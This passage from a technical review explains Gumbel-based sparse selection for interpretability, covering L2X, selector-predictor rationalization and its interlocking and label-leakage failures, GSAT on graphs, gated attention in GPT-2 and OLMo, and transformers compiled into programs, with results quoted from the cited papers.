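Noise is also less misleading with gates than with attention. When all the words in a 100-word text have equal scores, Gumbel-Softmax attention at a temperature of 0.8 often gives one word a large share of the weight. A hundred gates with p = 0.5 keep about 50 words, give or take five. The selection is just as random, but no single word stands out.

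### L2X: picking words to explain an existing model

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which explains a trained classifier by picking a fixed number of words from each text. It trains two additional networks. The selector scores every word, and the predictor tries to reproduce the classifier's output from the picked words alone. With ten words per text, each training step works as follows:

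1. L2X makes ten separate Gumbel-Softmax draws over the words of the text, at a temperature of 0.1.
2. For each word, it takes the largest of the ten values. This is usually close to 1 if one of the draws picked the word and close to 0 otherwise.
3. It multiplies the word vectors by these values and passes them to the predictor.
4. It adjusts both networks to raise the log-probability that the predictor gives to the classifier's output.

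Several draws can pick the same word, so L2X selects at most ten words during training. Its switches act on the raw words and need not sum to one, though they are not quite independent gates. After training, L2X removes the noise and takes the ten words with the highest scores.

The goal is to maximise the mutual information between the picked words and the classifier's output. Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal selector would choose, for each text x, the set of words S that minimises

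E[ −ln P(Y | x_S) ]

where Y is the classifier's output and x_S the picked words. Nobody knows this conditional probability exactly, so the predictor estimates it, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the method maximises mutual information only if the predictor's probabilities are exactly right.

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a convolutional classifier of IMDB film reviews averaging 231 words. When they blanked out all but the ten words L2X picked and reran the classifier, its answer stayed the same for over 90% of the reviews. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time, but this figure leaves out reviews that seemed neutral from those words. When L2X picked one sentence to explain a different classifier, that classifier's answer stayed the same for about 85% of the reviews, and people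 agreed with it for 77.4%.

### What the selector-predictor design guarantees

The selector and predictor can also form a classifier themselves, instead of explaining an existing model. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed this design in 2016. The selector decides which words to keep, the predictor classifies the text from those words, and both networks train together. According to *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the selector in current versions usually uses a separate Gumbel gate for each word.

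Keeping the whole text would normally give the best predictions, so training adds a penalty:

λ₁ |share of words kept − target| + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term pushes the share towards a target such as 10%, and the second favours unbroken phrases over scattered words.

In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call the main advantage of this design "certification of exclusion". The predictor never receives the dropped words, so they can't contribute to its output. Sparse attention excludes only hidden states, not words.

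This guarantee requires gates that are exactly zero, because a soft gate of 0.05 still lets through some information about the word. It also covers only the predictor. The selector processes the whole text, so a dropped word can influence which others it keeps. In "the plot was never dull", the selector might respond to "never" by keeping "plot" and dropping both "never" and "dull". The word "never" would then have changed the prediction without appearing in the explanation.

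### Interlocking

Yu and colleagues showed that the two networks can get stuck on a poor selection. In an example based on theirs, each text has two sentences, A and B, and A contains better evidence. The table shows the loss for a predictor that has adapted to A or to B.

| | Predictor adapted to A | Predictor adapted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks B | 20 | 2 |

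The best combination has a loss of 1. But if the selector picks B and the predictor has adapted to B, the loss is 2, and it rises if only one of the networks changes. Yu and colleagues call this interlocking.

Random choices don't necessarily prevent it. If the selector picks A with probability π, the average loss is 20 − 19π if the predictor has adapted to A and 2 + 8π if it has adapted to B. The lower of the two losses is 2 at π = 0, rises to 7.3 at π = 2/3, and falls to 1 at π = 1. A selector that starts by picking each sentence half the time is below π = 2/3, so the predictor does better by adapting to B. The selector then does better by picking B more often, which moves the pair toward a loss of 2 rather than 1.

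Yu and colleagues prove that the loss is concave in general, shaped like an upside-down bowl. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight-line function of the selection probabilities. Taking the lowest loss across all predictors gives a concave function, so training can get stuck at any of its ends. Soft attention can avoid this shape under certain conditions, because the predictor receives some of every sentence. However, the weights with the lowest loss may then favour the worse sentence. With sparsemax, training can get stuck again, because the predictor never learns to use sentences with zero weight.

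Yu and colleagues tested this on beer reviews with separate ratings for aspects such as aroma and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). Annotators had marked the relevant sentences. The first sentence is usually about appearance, so it is almost never the right one for aroma or palate. In one experiment, they first trained the predictor for 10 to 20 epochs (passes through the data) on first sentences alone. In another, they put a comma or full stop before the first sentence, and the choice of mark matched the rating in 70 to 80% of reviews.

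The F1 scores below measure how well the selection matches the annotators', with a maximum of 100. A2R is their proposed remedy.

| | Accuracy | First sentence picked | F1 | F1 with A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 epochs on first sentences | 82.6% | 14.5% | 61.5 | 69.2 |
| Aroma, 20 epochs | 76.8% | 80.5% | 11.0 | 46.3 |
| Aroma, 70% punctuation match | 84.7% | 12.6% | 63.4 | 69.0 |
| Aroma, 80% match | 83.3% | 99.9% | 3.4 | 53.2 |
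| Palate, 70% match | 83.9% | 24.3% | 47.3 | 50.1 |
| Palate, 80% match | 82.0% | 100% | 0.6 | 43.5 |

In the punctuation experiment, accuracy fell by less than two points while the explanations became almost worthless, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. These selectors learned by policy gradient instead of through Gumbel gates, but the theorem concerns the loss itself, so a different gradient estimate wouldn't remove the hump.

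A2R adds a second predictor that uses soft attention over the whole text. The selector learns from this predictor, and the loss also penalises disagreement between the two predictors. On the ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, with almost no change for appearance. After 20 epochs of training on first sentences, however, F1 for palate was 0.6 with or without A2R.

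### Passing on the label through arbitrary words

Interlocking involves a poor choice of evidence, but the selector can also use words as a code. Suppose it correctly classifies every review itself, then keeps only "the" from negative reviews and only "a" from positive ones. The predictor can then classify every review correctly from the kept word. If the two classes are equally common, the mutual information between the kept word and the output is ln 2, the highest possible value. High mutual information therefore doesn't show that the kept words were the evidence.

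*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) defines this problem, which is called label leakage. A selector leaks the label if knowing that it made the selection changes the probability of the label. In the example, the word "the" carries no information about a film, but knowing that this selector kept it reveals the label. L2X could learn such a code too, but Chen and colleagues' test would probably have exposed it, because they gave the selected words to the original classifier, which had never learned the code.

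Liu and colleagues tested whether selectors create such codes in practice. They first trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review without regard to the rating. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little genuine evidence of the rating. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests it had largely memorised the training fragments.

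Their second test is more convincing. They trained an attacker network to pick words from a review that would make the predictor give the wrong answer, and it succeeded very often against ordinary selector-predictor models. In one example, which Liu and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, the selector kept only a full stop from a positive review, and the predictor correctly gave a positive rating.

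### Remedies and recent results

Liu and colleagues also used the attacker to fix the problem, in a method they call A2I. During training, the predictor must give every class the same probability when it receives the attacker's words. For example, it should learn that a full stop reveals nothing about a beer, so the selector gains nothing by picking one. After this training, the attacker's success rate was close to 50%, the same as random guessing.

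A2I raised F1 by 0.9 to 9.0 points in all nine comparisons with the standard model on beer reviews. On hotel reviews rated for service, F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.0%. All the text results come from a single random seed, so small gains may be due to chance.

Earlier remedies also gave the predictor or selector extra information. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gave the selector a prediction of the label and added an adversary to check that the dropped words contained no useful evidence. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, this method did about as well as the standard model. FR shares one encoder between the selector and predictor, so the predictor's encoder also learns from full texts.

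A more powerful encoder doesn't necessarily help. When about 10% of words were kept, FR had an F1 of 50.8 on beer appearance with a small recurrent encoder, but 26.4 with BERT, a pre-trained transformer. A2I raised these scores to 57.7 and 33.6. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) treats failures with pre-trained models as a problem that needs its own solution.

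According to *This Reads Like That* (2023), Jacovi and Goldberg proposed a different order of steps in 2021. The model first classifies the full text, and then a search adds words to the explanation until those words alone give the same prediction. The selector then can't determine the answer in advance, but this approach no longer guarantees that the dropped words had no influence on it.

### GSAT: noise with a price on removing it

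A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each layer of a graph neural network updates a node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. An explanation might be the part of a molecule that makes it toxic.

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, introduced Graph Stochastic Attention, or GSAT, which puts a Gumbel gate on every edge:

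1. A graph network computes a vector for each node.
2. For each edge, a small network turns the vectors of its two nodes into a keep-probability p.
3. GSAT draws a gate for each edge, using Gumbel-Softmax at a temperature of 1.
4. The same graph network processes the graph again with each edge multiplied by its gate, and predicts the label.
5. Training minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty on the keep-probabilities.
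6. To explain a prediction, GSAT ranks the edges by p, without noise.

For some datasets, GSAT puts the gates on nodes instead, and an edge's gate is the product of the gates at its two ends.

The penalty is what most distinguishes GSAT from the word selectors. Summed over all edges, it is

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

where r is a preset probability, usually 0.7. It comes from an upper bound on how much information the thinned graph contains about the original. For each edge, the penalty is zero at p = 0.7, 0.36 when GSAT always keeps the edge, and 1.20 when it always drops it. So any certainty has a price, and certainty about dropping an edge is the most expensive.

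If an edge has no bearing on the label, moving its probability away from 0.7 would increase the penalty and do little to improve predictions, so the probability stays near 0.7. If the edge matters, its random absence makes predictions worse, so training pushes p towards 1. The explanation therefore consists of the edges that training has stopped dropping at random. The penalty does not require the important part of the graph to be small or connected, which is useful when the size of that part varies from one molecule to another.

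In training, r starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 every ten epochs until it reaches its final value. This lets the network begin with most of the graph and gradually work with fewer edges.

### How well GSAT explains graphs

Miao and colleagues used eight datasets, six of which have known explanations:

- Mutag contains molecules that may cause mutations, and the explanations are two chemical groups.
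- BA-2Motifs contains random graphs with either a house shape or a five-node ring attached.
- Spurious-Motif provides three datasets in which an attached shape determines the class. In training, the rest of the graph also tends to match the class, with a probability b of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.
- MNIST-75sp contains handwritten digits converted to graphs.
- Graph-SST2 (sentences as graphs) and OGBG-Molhiv (molecules that may inhibit HIV) have no known explanations, so they test only predictions.

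AUC measures the quality of explanations. It is the chance that a random important edge ranks above a random unimportant one, so it is 50% for random rankings and 100% for perfect ones. GIN and PNA are graph networks, and PNA is the more powerful of the two.

| | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | MNIST-75sp | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, GIN | 92.5 | 91.0 | 73.1 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 72.3 |
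| GSAT, GIN | 98.7 | 99.6 | 83.4 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 72.0 |
| GSAT, pre-trained GIN | 97.4 | 97.8 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 83.6 |
| GSAT, PNA | 93.8 | 99.1 | 84.7 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Miao and colleagues report that GSAT improves AUC by up to 20% and prediction accuracy by up to 5%. When trained from scratch with GIN, however, its AUC was slightly below that of the best earlier method on two of the six datasets. With the same type of network as the earlier methods, GSAT improved AUC by at most about 11 points, and the larger gains required PNA.

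With GIN, GSAT raised accuracy on the Spurious-Motif datasets from about 39% to between 44% and 53%, and changed it by no more than about half a point on the other datasets. With PNA, GSAT raised accuracy from 87.2% to 94.0% on MNIST-75sp but lowered it from 61.4% to 57.0% on Spurious-Motif with b = 0.9.

A theorem offers some support for the method. If one part of the graph determines the label, and the label determines that part, then selecting exactly that part is optimal for the information objective. But the second condition is restrictive, and it fails if either of two chemical groups can make a molecule toxic.

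Miao and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for every dataset without tuning it. Soft gates often take intermediate values at that temperature, so these results don't depend on sharp draws.

### Later criticism of GSAT

GSAT remains a standard point of comparison. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) uses it as its example of an inherently interpretable graph network, and *i-WiViG* (2025) builds it into a network for images. But in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues found limitations in several self-explaining graph networks and in the usual measures of their faithfulness.

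A more specific problem arises when GSAT receives its own explanation as input. If the highlighted edges contain all the relevant evidence, the model should highlight them again. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GSAT and other self-explaining graph networks often give a different explanation the second time. On BA-2Motifs, the scores of the important edges were mostly stable, while those of some unimportant edges changed.

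Tai and colleagues attribute the changes to how these networks score edges. GSAT applies its gates to the raw edges but computes the keep-probabilities from node vectors that already contain information from neighbours. When the explanation weakens some edges, the vectors of nearby nodes change, and so do the scores. In their account, training gives some edges a lasting high or low score based on the nodes they connect, while the scores of the others depend mainly on their surroundings.

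They also tested how the strength of the penalty affects this in a related model, SMGNN, which penalises the total weight of the edges. With a weak or moderate penalty, accuracy was around 95 to 97%. At the strongest setting, it fell to 81%, and the scores of important edges followed changes in their surroundings even more closely than the scores of unimportant edges did. Too strong a penalty can therefore destroy the explanation.

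Their remedy runs the model twice and lowers the scores that changed:

new score = max(0, (1 − ηΔ) × first score)

Here Δ is the size of the change and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an unimportant edge scores 0.9 and then 0.5, while an important edge scores 0.8 both times. With η = 1, the new scores are 0.54 and 0.80, so the important edge now ranks higher. Tai and colleagues report consistently better explanations with about 4 to 6% more computation. But a stable score can still be wrong if the model relies on a misleading edge both times.

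### How stable is ordinary graph attention?

Ordinary graph attention networks have no gates. Each node applies a softmax to its neighbours' scores, so adding a neighbour changes all the weights. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, added edges and neighbouring nodes to a few randomly chosen nodes. On Amazon-Photo, a graph of products, the F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.24 for a standard graph attention network (GAT), from 0.80 to 0.37 for the newer GATv2, and only from 0.85 to 0.81 for a graph transformer.

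Hu and colleagues also deleted edges in order of attention. On the original graph, deleting high-attention edges hurt predictions more than deleting low-attention ones, as expected if attention reflects importance. On the altered graph, deleting low-attention edges from GAT and GATv2 improved predictions. They interpret this as a complete loss of interpretability. But some of the deleted edges may have been the harmful ones they had added, in which case the low attention on them was appropriate.

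One method aimed to make attention more stable by training it to keep the same most important neighbours and predictions under the worst small changes to its weights. The training also kept it close to the original model's predictions and top-ranked neighbours. With this method, GAT's F1 score on Amazon-Photo was 0.87 before edges were added and 0.86 after. However, copying the original attention's top neighbours also preserves any mistakes in them.

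Stability alone is a poor goal. Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, also made GAT's predictions very stable, but GAT's F1 score was then only 0.44, even on the original graph.

Hu and colleagues did not test GSAT, so their results don't show whether random gates cope better with added edges. Miao and colleagues measured only stability between training runs, where GSAT did well. On BA-2Motifs with GIN, GSAT's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with 8.1 for the best earlier method. Leaving the noise on after training may be unhelpful. *Combining Stochastic Explainers and Subgraph Neural Networks can Increase Expressivity and Interpretability* (Spinelli, Guerra and colleagues, 2023) compared repeated random selections with taking the highest-scoring edges. In its illustration from BA-2Motifs, the random selections included more irrelevant edges.

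### What the noise contributes

Miao and colleagues also trained GSAT without noise, without the penalty, and without either. In the versions without noise, each edge's weight is p. The table shows the average AUC over the three Spurious-Motif datasets.

| | GIN | PNA |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, no penalty | 63.4 | 79.2 |
| Penalty only | 56.9 | 78.8 |
| Noise only | 66.1 | 80.5 |
| Noise and penalty | 75.3 | 86.3 |

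Noise alone raised the explanation AUC by only 2.7 points with GIN and 1.3 with PNA. These differences may be due to chance, since the versions without a penalty often varied by about 10 points between runs. The penalty alone made explanations worse with GIN and had little effect with PNA. Noise and the penalty together raised the AUC by 12 points with GIN and 7 with PNA.

Combining noise with a penalty probably works because neither is enough alone. Without noise, a weight of 0.7 on every edge loses no information, since the network can compensate by scaling up its other weights, so the penalty is unrelated to how much information gets through. With noise but no penalty, the network can raise every keep-probability to 1, which removes the noise and leaves no ranking to interpret. With both, removing noise from an edge increases the penalty, so the network benefits from doing so only where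 the edge matters.

Noise alone raised average prediction accuracy on the same datasets by about 5 points with GIN and 7 with PNA. These datasets contain misleading correlations, and random deletion makes it harder for the model to rely on any one of them.

When Miao and colleagues replaced their penalty with one that favours small weights, the explanations were consistently worse, even after tuning. Setting r close to zero, which also favours dropping edges, often lowered the AUC or made it more variable.

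This may also explain why the word selectors are more prone to interlocking. Their penalty controls how many words to keep but does not penalize certainty, so the selector can permanently drop a sentence and the predictor never learns to use it. In GSAT, an irrelevant edge still appears in about 70% of passes, so the predictor keeps learning from every part of the graph. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but results on BA-2Motifs are consistent with it. Liu and colleagues' standard selector-predictor model had an accuracy of 95% on that dataset but an F1 of 36 for its explanations, while GSAT ranked the edges almost perfectly. The models also used different graph networks, which may account for some of the gap.

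The Gumbel-Softmax attention in Wen and colleagues' text classifiers had noise but no penalty of this kind. Its closest match in the table is the noise-only version, where the improvement in explanations was small and uncertain.

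## Gumbel sampling inside transformers

A Gumbel gate can also control whether information passes from one token (a word or part of a word) to another inside a transformer. In two language models, such gates closed more than 99% of the attention connections with little loss of accuracy. Far fewer components were then needed to reproduce several simple behaviours. But the training penalised open gates and did not change the softmax temperature, so the result is weak evidence that a low temperature helps.

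### Why one heat map is not enough

GPT-2, a small language model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so a prediction depends on 144 sets of attention weights. There is also a path around each attention layer, known as a residual connection, because the layer adds its output to the vector it received. With a single head, the new vector for token i is

xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and vⱼ is the value that token j contributes.

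In *SparseBERT*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2021) found that the weights from each token to itself were the least important in BERT. Removing them changed the average score on a set of language tasks from 83.8 to 83.9. They attribute this to the residual connection, which carries a token's own content to the next layer even if the token gives itself no weight. A heat map of attention doesn't show this connection.

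A large weight can also have almost no effect. A head's weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to add. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied heads in vision transformers where many positions give most of their weight to the same token. In some of these heads, that token's value was close to zero, so the head added almost nothing. In others, the value had an ordinary size, and the head sent much the same information to every position. The two kinds of head can have similar heat maps, so a reader can't tell them apart from the weights alone.

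Much interpretability research has since turned from heat maps to circuits, which are sets of components, such as attention heads, that together produce a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to work from 2020 that described networks as features connected by understandable algorithms.

### Measuring the size of a circuit

If a few heads can reproduce a behaviour, a researcher has fewer parts to examine. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, used this as their main test of interpretability. In one task, the model reads "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" and should continue with a number above 63. They measured the circuit as follows:

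1. Run the model on this prompt and on a corrupted version in which the first year is 1301.
2. For each head, replace its output on the original prompt with its output on the corrupted one, and record how much the model's preference for correct answers falls.
3. Rank the heads by the size of this fall.
4. Keep the top k heads and freeze the others, by setting their outputs either to zero or to an average value.
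5. Find the smallest k that preserves at least 90% of the model's preference for correct answers.

The same steps work for individual attention connections. This test intervenes on the model, unlike the rank correlation that Wen and colleagues used, so it can show that the selected heads are enough to produce the behaviour.

However, step 2 tests one head at a time and can miss heads that matter only in combination, so a smaller circuit may exist. Circuit size also doesn't measure how hard each component is to understand, so a circuit of 10 heads with obscure roles may explain less than one of 20 heads with clear roles.

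### Gates on attention connections

Shi and colleagues used Gumbel gates on attention connections mainly to reduce the computation BERT needs. Each head had a gate for every pair of positions, and training penalised open gates. After training, the gates were the same for every text. With 91.2% of the connections closed, the average score on the language tasks was 80.9, compared with 83.8 for the full model.

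Shi and colleagues also compared these gates with soft gates that were trained without noise and rounded to on or off afterwards. The Gumbel gates gave higher accuracy on the two tasks they report. They attribute this to the mismatch between soft gates in training and rounded gates in use. They did not measure whether the remaining connections explained predictions better.

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, made the gates depend on the input. Their transformer predicts how a scene will change, and each token represents one object. The query qᵢ of the receiving token and the key kⱼ of the sending token determine both the gate and the attention weight:

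P(gate open) = 1 / (1 + exp(−qᵢ·kⱼ))

aᵢⱼ = gateᵢⱼ × exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The gate is exactly 0 or 1. The weights no longer have to sum to one, so a head can set all its gates to 0 when its output would not be useful.

Information can still travel indirectly. Suppose token 2 attends to token 1 in the first layer, and token 3 attends to token 2 in the second. Neither layer connects token 3 to token 1, but information from token 1 can reach token 3. Lei and colleagues count such routes by multiplying the gate matrices A of all the layers:

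(A_L + I) … (A₂ + I)(A₁ + I)

The identity matrix I represents the residual connection. In the example, the entry for tokens 3 and 1 is 1 because there is one route between them. If an entry is 0, no value can travel from one token to the other.

A token behind a closed gate can still influence the output, because its score stays in the denominator of the softmax. Suppose a head has 64 tokens. One has an open gate and a softmax score of 1, and the other 63 have closed gates and scores of −1. The open connection gets a weight of 0.10. If the scores of the closed tokens fall to −2, that weight rises to 0.24, although none of their values gets through.

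Training minimises the expected number of routes. Lei and colleagues found it difficult to choose a fixed penalty, because a strong one could close every gate. They instead set a cap on the prediction loss, equal to the loss of a fully connected model, and used the objective

E[routes] + λ(loss − cap)

Training raises λ when the loss is above the cap, which puts more emphasis on accurate predictions. When the loss is below the cap, λ falls and pruning continues.

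They tested whether the model found the right connections in a version of the game Pong, a physics simulation called CREATE, and recordings of real traffic. For comparison, they trained an ordinary transformer and counted a connection whenever its attention weight exceeded a threshold. The table shows the average number of differences from the true connections, or from human labels for traffic, so lower is better.

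| | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong connections, SPARTAN | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Wrong connections, ordinary transformer | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
| Prediction error, SPARTAN | 8.60 | 246.6 | 0.52 |
| Prediction error, ordinary transformer | 8.83 | 265.5 | 0.51 |

This is good evidence that the gates found meaningful connections, especially because Lei and colleagues gave the ordinary transformer the threshold that best matched the true answer. In the two simulations, they encoded each object separately, so each token started with information about only one object. A language model is harder to interpret because its tokens mix information from the first layer onwards. The comparison also doesn't show which change helped, since SPARTAN adds gates, noise and a penalty together.

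### Closing 99% of the connections in a language model

Draye and colleagues added the same gates to two pretrained language models and continued training them. They penalised the number of open gates in each layer instead of the number of routes through all the layers. An additional loss term kept each new model's predictions close to the original's.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
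| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Active attention connections | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their target loss. The targets were slightly higher than the original losses, equivalent to giving the correct next token about 2% less probability in GPT-2 and 4% less in OLMo. OLMo largely kept its performance on standard benchmarks.

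With 0.22% of connections open, an average GPT-2 head has about five to nine in a 64-token text, depending on whether the percentage counts connections to later tokens, which GPT-2 never uses. That is far fewer than one per token, so most tokens receive nothing from most heads. Draye and colleagues point out that a rule like "keep the k largest weights for each token" can't produce this pattern, because even k = 1 gives every token a connection in every head.

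The original GPT-2 put a lot of attention on the first token in most of its layers. In the gated version, this attention fell sharply after the first three layers and was close to zero from the sixth layer on. We would expect this if the original heads were putting unneeded weight on the first token, since a gated head can close its gates instead.

The formulas may also explain why noise didn't overwhelm the gates. In GPT-2, d is 64, so the score that controls a gate is eight times the softmax score. A gate is open half the time when the softmax score is 0, 98% of the time when it is 0.5, and more than 99.9% of the time when it is 1. Modest changes in the softmax score therefore make a gate nearly certain to open or close. In the word-sense model of Guo and colleagues, by contrast, the scores stayed small compared with the noise.

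Draye and colleagues also tested a longer context of 8,192 tokens, using a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with about 0.4% of its connections active. Its accuracy was 0.919 at finding a fact hidden in a long text and 0.922 at retrieving a hidden passkey. An ungated model with the same further training scored 0.918 and 0.925. Draye and colleagues describe these results as preliminary evidence.

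### Smaller circuits in a reorganised model

On a prompt where GPT-2 had to continue copying a sequence of letters, the gated model needed nine heads to reach the 90% threshold, while the original needed 61. The nine heads also had a clearer pattern, in which each token attended to a single earlier token at a fixed distance.

Other tasks included choosing the name of the person who receives a gift and completing the documentation of a computer function. Across these tasks, the gated models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Ranking components by their average importance over many prompts, instead of separately for each prompt, gave largely similar results.

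Draye and colleagues also examined attribution graphs for GPT-2. An attribution graph splits a model's computation into features, such as one that responds to words about size, and estimates how strongly each feature influences the others. Influence between features at different tokens has to pass through attention. Accounting for 90% of this influence took 16.1 times fewer pairs of keys and queries and 3.4 times fewer heads in the gated model than in the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the gated model accounted for 80% of the influence of the features for "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours because the computation could skip closed connections.

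Some of the reduction in circuit connections follows directly from the method, since a closed connection can't be part of a circuit. Active connections fell by a factor of about 450 in GPT-2 and 230 in OLMo, more than the circuits shrank. The drop in the number of heads is more informative, because closing most connections doesn't guarantee that fewer heads will matter.

The circuit test may also favour the gated models. They were trained with connections closed at random, which may have made them less sensitive to missing inputs. If freezing heads does more damage to an ordinary model, its circuit will seem larger. Draye and colleagues reduced this risk by trying both zero and average values for the frozen heads and reporting whichever gave the smaller circuit.

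A circuit found in the gated GPT-2 does not explain the original GPT-2. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions, only about 40 to 50% were the same. The overlap between individual connections was 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. They expected this because they aimed to reorganise the model's computation into a simpler form. But someone who needs to explain a model already in use would have to replace it with the gated version.

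Even for the gated model, they warn that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour". They recommend reporting sparsity together with tests of performance and interpretability.

### Why the gates are not a test of low temperature

Temperature doesn't change how often a rounded Gumbel gate opens, so here it affects only the gradient during training. Draye and colleagues don't report their gate temperature or compare different ones. The softmax that sets the remaining weights kept its usual temperature.

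The penalty is the more likely cause of the sparsity, because it directly rewards closing gates. Noise may have helped by making the model try different combinations of connections. Draye and colleagues didn't test noise and the penalty separately, as Miao and colleagues did in their graph networks. A version with the same penalty and rounding but no noise might work just as well.

### Transformers that convert into code

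In the gated language models, a softmax still sets the weights of the open connections. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) goes further by training transformers in which most choices end up discrete, so that a finished model can be converted into a Python program.

Each token in these models has a set of named variables, such as its word and its position. An attention head compares a query variable of one token with a key variable of the others, and copies a value variable from the token it selects. Training uses Gumbel-Softmax draws for three kinds of choice in each head:

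- Variables: which variable serves as the query, which as the key and which as the value.
- Matching rule: which key value each query value looks for. For example, position 5 could look for position 4.
- Attention: which token's value the head copies.

The variables and the matching rule are settings of the network, so a single draw applies to every text in a training step. Only the attention draw depends on the text, so it is the closest equivalent to the Gumbel-Softmax layers in Wen and colleagues' classifiers. The network also has heads that count matching tokens instead of copying from one, and feed-forward layers that work as lookup tables.

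The temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01 during training. Afterwards, Friedman and colleagues remove the noise and keep the most probable option for each choice. A head then attends to the nearest token that matches its rule, or to the first token if none matches. The resulting Python program gives the same outputs as this discrete transformer, so it completely and faithfully describes how the transformer computes its answers.

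In a small example of such a program, the model reads alternating letters and numbers and has to recall which number followed the last letter when it appeared earlier in the sequence. After "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1. The trained program has two heads and answered every test sequence correctly. The first head copies the previous token to each position, so the position of the 1 also records the "a" before it. The second head uses this record to find a number that came after an "a".

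On ordinary language tasks, the programs performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size. The table shows F1 for named entities and accuracy for the other tasks. The simple baseline ignores context or word order.

| | Program | Standard transformer | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people, places and organisations | 76.1 | 70.5 | 66.2 |
| Type of question | 85.6 | 88.6 | 74.8 |
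| Positive or negative film review | 77.9 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 93.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Topic of news article | 90.8 | 91.7 | 89.6 |

The results for film reviews and subjective sentences are weak evidence about attention, because the baseline did equally well without it. The results for names and question types are more convincing. All these models were small, and the standard transformers lacked the extensive pre-training of a model like BERT.

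The programs also got more than 99% of output tokens right on five of seven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. When Friedman and colleagues used longer inputs and more symbols, accuracy fell for both kinds of model, but it fell much further for the programs. In the hardest setting, the gap was more than 50 percentage points.

### Why the discrete choices are hard to learn

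Friedman and colleagues blame this gap mainly on training, because for many of the tasks a person can write a program of the same kind that is always correct. To investigate, they took a two-layer solution for reversing a sequence, set some of its parts by hand and trained the rest. The table gives accuracy in three runs with sequences of up to 16 tokens.

| Part left for training to find | Accuracy in three runs |
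|---|---|
| None of the parts below | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| Inputs of the feed-forward layer | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| Matching rule, first attention layer | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| Variables, first attention layer | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| Matching rule, second attention layer | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |
| Variables, second attention layer | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |
| All of these parts | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |

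They conclude that attention layers are the hardest part to train, and that training fails if even one attention component starts at random. The results mostly support this, except for the matching rule in the first layer.

Noise may contribute to the difficulty. The attention scores in these models lie between 0 and 1. If training adds full-sized Gumbel noise directly to these scores, a single matching token among eight is selected only 28% of the time. Training can't fix this by widening the gap between scores, because they can't exceed 1. The 28% figure is calculated from the published formula, and nobody appears to have tested whether the noise explains the failures.

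*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) examines what is lost when soft choices become discrete. Partway through training on addition, a model with soft choices got every digit of the answer right 90.50% of the time, but the program extracted from it at that point did so only 14.16% of the time. Continuing to lower the temperature helped the model adapt, but the final program still reached only 56.12%. In another task, all five training runs reached at least 99.89% accuracy with soft choices, but only one of the final programs was always correct.

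These losses suggest that sharpening attention is risky in general. A network can come to depend on mixtures of several options, and its later layers may not work properly when one option gets nearly all the weight.

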